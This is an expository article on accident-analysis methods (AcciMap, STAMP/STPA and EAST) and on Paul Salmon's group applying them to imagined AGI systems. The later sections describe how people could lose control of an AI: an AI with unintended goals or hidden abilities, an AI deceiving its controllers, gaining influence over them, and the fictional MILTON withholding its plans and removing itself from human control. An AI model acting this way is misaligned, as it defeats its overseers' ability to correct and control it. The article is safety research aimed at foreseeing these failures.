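# The accident-analysis methods behind Paul Salmon's work on artificial general intelligence

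## Rasmussen's framework and AcciMap

Paul Salmon is a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia. Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the study of how people, technology and organisations work together, and how to design them for safety and performance. According to his university staff profile, *Professor Paul Salmon RP*, Salmon has more than 22 years of experience in applied research, in fields including road and rail safety, aviation, defence, healthcare and outdoor recreation. Much of this research examines why accidents happened. Salmon now also leads a research programme on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his papers means a future AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The programme is based on the assumption that methods built to explain train crashes and ferry sinkings can also identify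 how a system that does not exist yet might fail.

Other people invented most of those methods. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, set out a risk management framework in 1997 and then, with Inge Svedung, developed AcciMap, a diagram that arranges the factors contributing to an accident by level, from government down to equipment, and links them. Salmon has used AcciMap heavily, tested it and increasingly criticized it. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a matter of control and feedback, and STPA, the hazard-analysis method that goes with it. Neville Stanton, Salmon, Guy Walker and colleagues developed EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information.

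A sociotechnical system, such as road transport, is the people, organisations, rules and technology that together do a job. An emergent failure arises from interactions between a system's parts, so nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one by one. For example, a hospital may have a working infusion pump, a correct prescription and a competent nurse, and still deliver ten times the right dose because the pump and the prescription use different units. Retrospective analysis explains an accident that has happened, while prospective analysis, which anyone worried about AGI would want, tries to identify failures before they happen.

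### Levels, feedback and drift

Rasmussen's framework grew out of a series of disasters. In *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, a history and review that Salmon co-wrote, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues point to Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle in 1986 and the Zeebrugge ferry in 1987 as events that moved safety researchers away from explaining accidents by one person's error. Rasmussen had trained in electronics and approached safety as a control problem. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature because it can both sense the temperature and adjust the heating. Rasmussen thought a dangerous process, such as a chemical reaction or a stream of traffic, also had to be controlled, and he treated everyone from ministers to machine operators as part of the system that controls it.

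The framework arranges these people in levels: government, regulators, the company, its management, the staff, and the work itself. Decisions pass down through these levels. A government passes a law, a regulator turns it into rules, a company turns the rules into policy, managers write schedules and instructions, and staff carry them out. Information about the work has to come back up, because a minister or a chief executive cannot see the state of the brakes. Rasmussen's followers call a system "vertically integrated" when both flows work. When one of them fails, people at the top keep issuing instructions without knowing the condition of the process they are directing.

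The last part of Rasmussen's framework is drift, which he called migration. Any organisation has some freedom in how it does its work, within three limits. Past the first it goes broke, past the second its staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third the work is unsafe. Managers under cost pressure move the work away from the financial limit, and staff looking to save effort move it away from the workload limit. Both tend to move it towards the safety limit, through small, sensible adjustments that cause no harm at the time. After enough of these adjustments, an accident is, in Rasmussen's phrase, "waiting for release", and an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers it.

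If that is right, asking who made the last mistake is not very useful, since somebody else would soon have made a similar one. Several teams have since treated the framework's claims as predictions and checked them against accidents in public health, policing and emergency response. These checks are weaker than they sound, because an analyst who examines only accidents cannot tell whether the same pressures and communication failures also exist in organisations that had no accident.

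### How to draw an AcciMap

AcciMap turns the framework into something an analyst can do on a large sheet of paper. The standard version, as Hulme, Stanton and colleagues describe it in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, has six levels:

1. government policy and budgeting
2. regulatory bodies and associations
3. local government and company management
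4. technical and operational management
5. physical processes and the activities of the people involved
6. equipment and surroundings

Rasmussen and Svedung left little guidance on how to fill in an AcciMap, and later researchers wrote the instructions. The most recent set, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reproduces, has ten steps. The analyst sets the scope, collects the evidence (inquiry reports, interviews, logs) and adapts the six levels to the industry. The analyst then draws an Actor Map, which shows every person and organisation with a share of responsibility, each on its level. Next, the analyst lays out the sequence of events, identifies the contributory factors, puts each one on the level where it arose, and draws an arrow wherever one factor helped to cause another. The finished diagram is reviewed twice, the second time by people who know the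 industry. The analyst can then derive recommendations by asking what would have removed each factor.

### A worked case: the Tempe collision

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew an AcciMap of a collision more directly relevant to AI than most. They tried eight methods on it, looking for one that a proposed British road collision investigation branch could use.

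At about 21:58 on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. An investigator looking for someone to blame could have stopped at the Uber operator, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Tempe police alleged that the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and counted that the operator looked down 204 times over 11.8 miles. The operator disputed the allegation about the phone.

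Stanton and colleagues added two levels, national committees and international influences, above the usual six. Their Actor Map had 19 actors across these eight levels. For each actor, they asked what it had done, or failed to do, that shaped the outcome. The resulting AcciMap contained 39 decisions, actions and events.

Following the map's arrows upwards from the driver's seat shows how the method works. The operator looked up about half a second before the impact, too late to steer clear. Looking down was partly the job, because Uber wanted its operators, who worked alone on eight-hour shifts, to note anything of interest on a tablet in the centre console. The car's software identified Herzberg on its third attempt and determined that emergency braking was needed, but the car did not brake because Uber's engineers had disabled the braking system, whose false alarms could make the ride erratic.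 Uber was testing in Arizona because California's regulators had insisted on a permit for such tests and revoked the cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor had then encouraged the company to test there. At the top of the map, no national or international standard specified how to design or test such a vehicle.

Other arrows start from conditions on the street. The place where Herzberg crossed looked like a pedestrian crossing, and only small unlit signs directed people to the real one further up. The spot was also on the direct route to a homeless shelter. The map also includes the autopsy's finding of methamphetamine and marijuana.

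Stanton and colleagues derived 21 recommendations, with at least one for every level. Only two are at the levels of driving and equipment: keeping one person's eyes on the road at all times and putting phones in the glovebox. At higher levels they proposed two operators who swap tasks, dual controls, leaving the emergency braking switched on, a proper analysis of the operator's workload, better street lighting, and permits for road tests. Sacking the operator would have achieved almost none of this, which is the best argument for the method. The list has some padding, though, because ten of the 21 call for standards, laws, permits or their enforcement, repeated in slightly different words across the top four levels. An AcciMap also doesn't weight its factors, so a missing international standard gets the same kind of box as a disabled brake, although reconnecting the brake might have saved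 Herzberg's life that night.

Stanton and colleagues also worked from provisional evidence, using a short preliminary report and news coverage before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

AcciMap came out best of the eight methods overall, but this result calls for some caution. Stanton and colleagues took two of their four sets of criteria, the six system levels and the seven tenets of accident causation, from the 1997 paper in which Rasmussen introduced AcciMap. They admit that its good score on the tenets is perhaps no surprise. They also scored the methods for practicality themselves. AcciMap's failure on one tenet is more telling. It cannot represent the migration of work from safe to unsafe, which is central to Rasmussen's theory, because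 it is a static diagram and migration takes place over time. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding causal loop diagrams, which trace how feedback pushes a system in one direction or another.

### What the published maps add up to

With 39 factors, the Tempe map is about average. Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 AcciMap studies from 2000 to 2015, covering ten fields from nuclear power to hospital infections, and found a mean of 38 factors and a range of 7 to 71. Fifteen of the studies don't explain how the map was made, so readers can't check why a given factor is on it. Waterson and colleagues call one motive for drawing AcciMaps rhetorical, because in fields where people still blame accidents on a few bad workers, a page full of boxes and arrows is a persuasive way to argue against that view.

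In *The big picture on accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020) merged 23 AcciMap analyses from peer-reviewed journals into a single map covering many industries. They extracted every contributory factor and every link from the analyses and sorted them by theme. The merged map contains 5,587 factors of 79 types. That is over 240 factors per analysis, far above the usual 38, presumably because some of the analyses pool many incidents. Salmon and colleagues concluded that a common set of factors plays a part in major accidents whatever the industry. They also concluded that factors researchers used to associate only with "sharp-end" workers, the drivers, pilots and nurses in direct contact with the hazard, occur at several levels of the system.

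The Tempe case makes the second conclusion easy to believe. The operator's looking away, the engineers' choice to switch off the braking and the governor's invitation were all human decisions made under pressure. But the method itself accounts for part of the finding, because anyone who starts with six empty rows and instructions to consider each one will probably put something in every row.

Two studies that counted the factors at each level, however, found more at the lower end of the system. Hulme and colleagues reviewed 73 studies, of which 20 used AcciMap and the rest used one of three comparable methods, and found more factors among equipment, staff and operating processes. *The good, the bad, and the lost* (Naweed, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Salmon, examined 49 investigation reports on trains that had passed a red signal. About 62% of the 859 factors it identified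 were at the level of physical processes and the activities of the people involved. The largest single factor was the driver's mental engagement or lack of it.

Naweed and colleagues lean towards the explanation that rail investigators look hardest at the driver and write down what they find there, although most causes of accidents may really lie close to the accident. Stanton and colleagues say much the same of road collisions, where the data come mainly from the bottom two levels. An AcciMap can only be as systemic as the report it is based on, and pooling thousands of factors does not remove a bias that most of the reports share.

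Analysts do not always use AcciMap as Rasmussen intended. In *The war on accidents* (2020), Salmon, Hulme and colleagues concluded that researchers were applying it in ways inconsistent with systems thinking, the view that accidents come from interactions across a whole system. They also said that current models and methods deal poorly with the part that normal, competent work plays in accidents, the migration of work practices, feedback loops and emergent behaviour. This is a serious admission from the method's most prolific users. Those four topics are most of what distinguishes Rasmussen's theory from older ones, and anyone hoping to forecast emergent failures particularly needs a method that can handle emergent behaviour.

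### Whether two analysts draw the same map

If two competent people analyse the same accident and produce different maps, they will also recommend different remedies, and at least one employer will spend money in the wrong place. Researchers test for this by measuring reliability and validity. Reliability is agreement between analysts, or between one analyst's work on two occasions. Validity, in most of these studies, is agreement with a reference analysis by experts.

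Kate Branford did an early study of the method at the Australian National University, *An investigation into the validity and reliability of the AcciMap approach*. She wrote a set of AcciMap guidelines and had several people use them independently to analyse the same accident. The maps had features in common, but every participant's map differed from the experts' and from everyone else's. Some of the differences were trivial, and a better procedure could have removed others. Branford considered the rest important and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis depend on judgement.

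Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, quantified the problem by comparing four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The AcciMap studies shared 38% of their causal factors and the STAMP studies shared 65%, while the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. Because there was only one pair of studies for each method, the difference between 38% and 65% could be due as much to the analysts as to the methods. The 8% overlap is harder to dismiss, since all four studies examined the same accident.

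Two larger experiments, both co-authored by Salmon, have since produced similar results. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared people's analyses with an expert's, using AcciMap, STAMP-CAST (the accident-analysis version of STAMP) and a newer method called AcciNet. They scored the results with signal detection theory, which takes account of false alarms as well as correct detections. All three methods achieved moderate results, which Hulme and colleagues considered unsatisfactory. For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues recruited 30 expert analysts, whose 180 hours of work yielded 360 comparisons. Correlations were positive but only weak to moderate for every method. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with STAMP-CAST than with AcciMap, while analysts were about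 equally consistent with themselves whichever method they used.

In a study of patient safety, *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon and King found that AcciMap users were good at placing factors on the correct level of the healthcare system but only moderately good at identifying the relationships between them. These relationships, drawn as arrows, matter because AcciMap is based on the idea that accidents come from interactions between factors. Without the arrows, an AcciMap only lists the factors by level.

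Waterson and colleagues argue that strict tests of reliability and validity may be inappropriate for AcciMap, because analysts use it to understand an accident and suggest countermeasures, not to establish its root cause. They are content to call the method general and simple but not necessarily accurate. That is reasonable for teaching or starting a discussion, but much less reassuring when an organisation uses the map to choose safety measures. The objection in Branford's thesis is that those measures may leave the real problem in place.

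### A list of factors as a remedy

Analysts probably disagree partly because AcciMap gives them no list of factors to choose from. One analyst might write "poor supervision" where another writes "inadequate staffing", and it is unclear whether they mean the same thing. Salmon's group has therefore worked on classification schemes. In *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested one for outdoor activities such as school camps and guided trips. It had 14 broad codes, divided into 107 specific ones. Eleven practitioners used it twice to code factors from four incident reports.

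| Average agreement | 14 broad codes | 107 specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same person on two occasions | 83.6% | 74% |
| Different people, first and second attempt | 68.8%, 73.9% | 58.5%, 64.1% |
| With the scheme's creators, first and second attempt | 73.9%, 75.3% | 67.6%, 70.8% |

Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity. The test was also easier than analysing a real accident, because the practitioners only had to label factors from a list they were given. An analyst of a real accident has to find the factors first and then decide how they connect.

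Three years later, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020) offered a broader remedy in *Something for everyone*. They turned the 79 factor types from their synthesis into a generic scheme for any industry, spread over the six standard levels. A shared vocabulary lets analysts add up results from many accidents, which free-form maps do not allow. Stanton, Box and colleagues (2023) have since developed similar lists for road collisions in *Using actor maps and AcciMaps for road safety investigations*. It is less certain that such a list brings analysts into closer agreement. In the outdoor study, agreement fell as the number of codes rose, and 79 is much closer to 107 than to 14. A list of factors also doesn't help analysts agree on which factors to connect with arrows.

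### The need for an event

An analyst can begin an AcciMap only after something has gone wrong, though it need not be a disaster. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) used reports of serious near misses to look for factors that had protected the aircraft as well as factors that had endangered it. This partly answers the complaint that accident researchers study only failures, although a near miss is still an event with witnesses and a report.

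*Designing System Reforms* reports that studies using AcciMap and similar methods have concentrated on how accidents happen rather than how to prevent them, and finds no obvious reason why the methods could not do both. The prevention work it proposes still starts from data on past incidents. An analyst could also go through the 79 factor types and ask whether each might arise in some future system. This would be a sensible way to catch repeats of past problems, but it would be far less likely to catch a failure that arises from a new combination of parts, because the list contains only what investigators have already seen in settings such as railways and hospitals. An analyst studying an AGI system that exists only as a description also has no final event from which to start drawing causal links.

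## STAMP and STPA

Engineers can use STPA without an accident to study, even while a system is still a rough concept, which makes it an obvious candidate for studying AGI. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the standard guide to the method, the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA only makes sense, though, to someone who accepts STAMP, Leveson's account of why accidents happen.

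### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STAMP, which Leveson set out in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, holds that an accident happens when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can software that does exactly what its developers intended, if they misunderstood the conditions it would run in. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for parts that might fail, such as a valve, a sensor or a tired operator, and then added a backup or a barrier. Leveson thinks this approach misses a growing share of accidents.

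*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the point with the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the pellets and produced gas. Liquid in a neighbouring vessel then rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. Closing the line also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief valves had worked as designed.

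Everyone at the plant had thought the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, because tests had once shown that it did not. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was climbing, and the control computer, which engineers had set up for normal operation, did not stop them.

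The distinction between a failed component and a badly designed protection system matters in practice, although a sceptic could reply that the second is just an example of the first. An engineer who goes through a plant asking what happens if each part breaks could easily miss the case in which the line to the flare closes as designed.

### The parts of a control loop

STAMP uses only a few terms, each illustrated here with an example from the Moerdijk plant. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to keep a process within bounds, such as the plant's operators or its control computer. A control action is a command from the controller, such as turning up the heat. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the process, such as a temperature reading. The process model is the controller's representation of the process and its current state, which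 is a mental model in a person and may be a set of variables in software. The operators' process model included the belief that the catalyst could not react.

A safety constraint is a limit that the controllers have to enforce, such as a maximum reactor pressure. The control structure is the whole arrangement of these loops, in which Dutch regulators oversee Shell, Shell's managers oversee the operators, and the operators control the reactor. It looks much like Rasmussen's levels, except that each line stands for a specific command or report, which makes weak links easier to spot. At Moerdijk, the regulators' annual inspections established that Shell had the right written procedures but included only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

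Many accidents involve a controller whose process model does not match reality because of poor training, a software flaw, or feedback that is wrong, late or missing. This part of STAMP is the easiest to apply to AI, since the people in charge of an AI system can be badly wrong about its capabilities.

### The four steps of STPA

The example used here is an illustration made for this text. A city lets an AI decide which ambulance goes to which emergency call.

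**Step 1: define losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, in this case the death of a patient whom prompt treatment would have saved. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as a patient in a life-threatening emergency waiting more than eight minutes for an ambulance. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which here is that an ambulance must reach every such patient within eight minutes.

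**Step 2 is to model the control structure.** The AI orders crews either to go to a call or to stand by at a place such as a stadium. The crews report their status, such as "free" or "at hospital", by pressing a button on a tablet. A human supervisor watches the AI's screen and can overrule the AI. Above them, the managers of the ambulance service set targets and receive monthly figures.

In **step 3**, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking how each control action could create a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways, and the later *STPA Introduction* (2020) adds commands given out of order to the third.

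| How the control action is unsafe | Ambulance example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI sends nobody to a man in cardiac arrest |
| Given when harmful | The AI sends the only free ambulance in the district to a sprained ankle |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The AI sends an ambulance to a stroke patient ten minutes late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI keeps a crew at the stadium for an hour after the crowd has gone home |

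In the fourth step, the analyst builds loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen. The AI might send the ambulance late because its server crashed, which any older method would also identify. But suppose the AI first orders the nearest crew listed as free to go, and that crew is still handing over another patient at the hospital. Crews have got into the habit of pressing the "free" button as soon as they arrive there, because managers judge them on how quickly they become available again. Ten minutes later, the AI detects that the ambulance has not moved and sends another. The supervisor could have stepped in, but their screen shows the same false status.

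No component failed in this scenario, since the software chose the nearest free crew and the tablet transmitted what the crew pressed. The remedy is to change the target, or to have the hospital confirm each handover before the AI counts the crew as free. The human supervisor may also be a weak safeguard, because a supervisor who relies on the AI's data will tend to share its mistakes.

Analysts using STPA ask why the feedback might be wrong, but answering that question requires knowing what ambulance crews do when they have a target to meet.

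### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson's best evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes from a fertilizer plant. In 2022 Kamran Jamal and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP, a standard method in the process industry. In HAZOP, a team considers how conditions in the plant might deviate from the design, such as a pipe having no flow. An expert HAZOP team had examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The lack of a valve cutoff contributed to it, and the HAZOP team had overlooked this. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same system using the information available before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and less than half the time that the HAZOP team had used.

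The result is impressive, but the researchers had picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could at best have tied with STPA. A fairer test would use many plants, including some where HAZOP had caught the problem and STPA might miss it.

A University of Queensland project had more mixed results. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried STPA, FMECA, HAZID and SAfER on self-driving haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely operated coal plant. FMECA works through the ways each piece of equipment can fail, while HAZID is a broader, looser discussion of hazards. SAfER, a newer systems method like STPA, concentrates on how people make decisions. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each one-day workshop and rated the methods out of five.

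| Method, in the order taught | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The effectiveness scores are too close together to mean much, especially as nobody collected the final survey at one of the three workshops. They also measure participants' opinions of the methods, not how many real hazards each one uncovered. STPA scored lowest for ease of learning, but those scores fall in exactly the order in which the methods were taught, and STPA was taught last, after two in the afternoon. Participants did like its diagram of who controls what. Hassall and colleagues found that all four methods produced similar information, and recommended a hybrid starting with that diagram.

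### The control structure of Australian roads

Salmon's group has mostly used the second step of STPA by itself. *Who is in control of road safety?* (Salmon, Read and Stevens, 2016) modelled the control structure of road transport in Queensland. It found fewer formal controls than in other safety-critical fields, and many relationships in which one party could influence another without controlling it.

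In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2023) extended this model to all of Australia and to new technology. The researchers drafted it over three two-hour workshops, and ten outside specialists then checked it, using automated vehicles and cameras that detect drivers on their phones as test cases. One half of the model covers the design and construction of new technology, and the other covers its operation on the road. Government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts and universities share one level, which has 28 actors in the design half and 33 in the operations half.

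The researchers looked for gaps using their own knowledge and the specialists' comments, and by comparing the model with published control structures for aviation, rail, construction and a military missile exercise. Some of the missing controls were institutions. Australia had no independent road safety regulator, and its transport safety investigators covered aircraft, trains and ships but not cars. There was also no process requiring manufacturers to tell governments or buyers if they found that their cars' vision was unreliable in certain weather.

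The gaps in feedback are more interesting because they concern problems that might build up unnoticed. Cyclists may learn that automated cars always stop for them and start pulling out in front of traffic. Eventually a cyclist will mistake an ordinary car for an automated one. Read and colleagues knew of no road system that could systematically monitor this kind of change in behaviour.

Read and colleagues reached these useful findings without a crash to analyse, but they did not go on to list unsafe control actions or build loss scenarios. They suggested STPA as future work and warned that it does not explicitly identify emergent risks, meaning risks from failures that interact. They added that evidence of its reliability and validity was limited, and that its results can become unwieldy.

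Salmon, a co-author of that paper, also wrote in 2023 about how HFE could help make AGI safe, and named STPA among five methods for forecasting the emergent properties and risks of complex systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "emergent" has two meanings. STPA can uncover a harmful interaction between parts that all work, as at Moerdijk. It is weaker when two things go wrong separately and make each other worse, because the analyst examines unsafe control actions one at a time. In the ambulance example, the analyst would list the crew left at the stadium and the ambulance sent to the sprained ankle on separate rows, and no step requires considering what happens if both occur on the same evening.

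Salmon's group does not appear to have published a full STPA of an AGI system. Its study of an AGI that manages road traffic, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), used EAST Broken Links, in which analysts forecast risks by working out what would happen if information failed to pass between parts of a system. In *When tomorrow comes* (2024), Salmon, McLean and colleagues applied that method and one based on Work Domain Analysis to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft. Work Domain Analysis maps a system from its purposes down to its physical objects. So Salmon's endorsement of STPA for AGI does not rest on the group's own experience of applying it to AGI.

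### STPA and loss of control of AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) went further in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which uses STPA to sort the ways people might lose control of an AI system. They took the simplest possible control loop, a human controller and a process that contains an AI, and examined how an advanced AI could make each part go wrong.

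Some of the resulting causes are familiar AI safety concerns under new headings. For example, the controller's process model may be wrong because the AI has goals its developers did not intend, or more ability than tests revealed. The human causes come more from safety engineering. A human controller may be too slow, or may know that a system should be switched off but refuse because their business depends on it. A government may relax its rules after a few quiet years, mistaking good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary.

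Barrett and colleagues tried their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list straightforward to use and many of its entries relevant, but because they wrote it, they are not the best judges of how easy it is to use. They also report that Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system in a 2025 hazard analysis and showed that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

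They call it an open question whether their framework can be applied to AGI. In its favour, they note that analysts have already used STPA on organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively more intelligent than the executive. They concede that an AI may differ from a workforce in its speed and in how widely it could deceive. They leave out systems that have several AI agents, modify themselves or have no single controller, and they say little about the managers and regulators above the human operator. These omissions made the study manageable, but they removed most of the interactions that are the main reason to choose STAMP over an older method.

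### Whether a hierarchy fits

Scott McLean, who works with Salmon at the University of the Sunshine Coast, doubts that STAMP suits advanced AI. In 2023 McLean argued that future systems will probably be networks without a hierarchy, so methods based on hierarchy may no longer be relevant. Read and colleagues take a related criticism from Gavan Lintern and Peter Kugler, that hierarchical control encourages micromanagement and relies on feedback, so managers react to problems after they emerge.

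A defender of STPA can answer that the hierarchy describes who constrains whom and need not match an organisation chart. One process can have several controllers, and Leveson credits the fertilizer team with finding conflicts between their commands, among other problems. Barrett and colleagues draw sideways links between control systems as well as vertical ones, though they don't analyse them. Australian road transport is already a loose network of people who influence more than they control, and drawing it as a control structure showed where control was missing. If an analyst did the same for a proposed network of AGI systems and found nobody able to enforce a safety constraint, that would be a strong reason not to build the network. Barrett and colleagues make a similar argument about AI that may prove uncontrollable.

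This answer works well for a network that stays roughly the same during the analysis. It works less well if AI agents form and drop connections by the hour, or if an AI gains influence over the people who are supposed to control it, because the diagram would soon be out of date. Nobody has yet shown that STPA can handle such changes. Read and colleagues suggest partly avoiding the hierarchy by taking the controls out of the STAMP diagram and adding them to an EAST model as another network.

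## EAST, broken links and two imagined AGI systems

An EAST diagram shows who passes information to whom, whether or not one is in charge of the other, so EAST does not need a hierarchy. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Salmon describes a project, funded by the Australian Research Council, in which Salmon's group looked for ways that two imagined AGI systems might fail. The systems were MILTON, the road traffic manager, and the Executor, the uncrewed combat aircraft system.

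### Three drawings of one system

An EAST analyst draws three networks of the same system. The task network shows the tasks and how they depend on one another. The social network shows the agents (people, organisations or machines) and who communicates with whom. The information network shows what the agents need to know and how those pieces of information are related.

*Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) presents networks for the Tempe collision, with 16 tasks, 19 agents and 26 pieces of information. Stanton counted nine tasks, five agents and eight pieces of information as "broken". For example, the car gave no warning that the operator needed to take over.

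The analyst combines the three networks into one diagram by labeling each piece of information with the agents who hold it and the tasks that depend on it. The diagram then shows where information is held and where it must be sent.

This way of working rests on distributed situation awareness, which Stanton, Stewart, Salmon and colleagues developed in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you, and researchers usually study it in one pilot or one driver. On the distributed view, people and machines each hold different information, and the system works if they pass the right information to one another in time. Their views have to be compatible but need not be the same, and one agent can make up for what another has missed. At Tempe, the car's software had detected an obstacle and the operator had not. The system therefore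 held information that might have saved Elaine Herzberg, but the person who could have acted on it didn't have it. The method uses "awareness" loosely when it applies the word to a machine, requiring only that the machine holds information somebody else needs.

EAST is most reliable when the analyst can record a team at work, which is impossible for an AGI system that does not exist. For a study of a submarine returning to periscope depth, Stanton counted the messages in a transcript of what the crew said. There were 29 links between nine agents, and the operations officer sent 66 messages while the captain sent ten.

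### Breaking the links

In 2017 Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, turned EAST into a way of looking for future failures. They started from the premise that most accidents, if not all, happen at least partly because information did not get through. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, nobody had told the bridge about the doors. The new method, EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), has four steps:

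1. Choose a link in the task network or the social network.
2. Use the combined diagram to list every piece of information that should pass along it.
3. For each piece, suppose that it does not arrive, and write down what could follow.
4. Propose a remedy.

The analyst repeats this for every link in those two networks. Stanton and Harvey don't do this for the information network, because information only goes missing when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

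Stanton and Harvey's test case was a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea, simulating a missile, so that a frigate's crew can practise detecting one. The jet had no radar altimeter to measure its exact height. After a Hawk struck the sea in 2000, killing no one, the navy raised the minimum height, and raised it again when less experienced pilots joined the programme. Stanton and Harvey worked mainly from interviews with one expert to draw networks of seven agents, ten tasks and 25 pieces of information. They broke 31 links and recorded 137 risks.

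One of those links runs from the pilot to the "duty holder", the person accountable for the risk to life. If the link fails to carry reports of near misses, the duty holder never learns of them. The expert confirmed that pilots vary in what they report, because they disagree about what counts as a near miss. This finding is useful, but the proposed remedy, that pilots must clearly report all relevant incidents, mostly restates the risk as an instruction.

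The main finding was that safety measures can move a risk from one group to another. Flying higher protects the pilot but makes the exercise less realistic, so the frigate's crew are less prepared for a real attack. But Stanton and Harvey had already included this trade-off in an AcciMap of the case's background, so breaking the links did not uncover it.

They also claim that EAST-BL provides a structured way to identify all the risks in a system, and that nobody can know whether an EAST network is complete. These claims do not fit together well, because an analyst can only break links that someone has thought to include in the network.

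### MILTON

Researchers who study a future system have no users to interview and no accidents to investigate. They call this the envisioned world problem, a term that goes back to a 1999 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods. They usually respond by writing a description of the system detailed enough to analyse, which is called an envisioned world.

For *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, Scott McLean, Salmon and six colleagues imagined an AGI system called the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, or MILTON. They set it in about 2050, to match forecasts of when AGI would arrive. An Australian state government owns MILTON and has given it four goals: safety, efficiency, less environmental harm and an economically sustainable road system. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but people still drive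 some of the cars. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

The researchers worked this out in three online workshops, drawing on their group's control structure for Australian roads. Six of them then spent two days together drawing the EAST networks. The other two, Neville Stanton and Chris Baber, reviewed the drafts, and the six revised them until they all agreed. Four people combined the networks. McLean alone then broke the links and wrote down the risks. Salmon checked the risks, and then the rest of the team did. Brandon King sorted the risks into categories and McLean checked the sorting. They settled disagreements by discussion and published no figures on how often they disagreed.

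The task network has only five nodes: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. These contain 37 smaller tasks. To measure how closely the nodes are connected, the researchers calculated the network's density, which is the share of possible links that exist:

density = number of links ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of nodes. Each node can link to every node except itself, and a link from A to B counts separately from one from B to A. The task network has 15 links, so its density is 15 ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.75. The researchers take this as a sign that poor performance of one task would seriously affect the others. That may be true, but tasks as broad as "road system operations" and "road system monitoring" are almost certain to be connected.

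### From a missing message to a risk

One link in the social network runs from MILTON to its human controllers and should carry, among other information, MILTON's plans. If the plans do not arrive, the controllers cannot compare them with what they programmed MILTON to do. They then don't know what MILTON intends and may be unable to keep enough control over it. McLean recorded this as one risk, and the team placed it in the category of MILTON removing itself from human control.

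Repeating the exercise produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A risk can fall into several categories, so the category counts in each column add up to more than the column's total.

| Category of risk | Task links (141 risks) | Agent links (222 risks) | All (363 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
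| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
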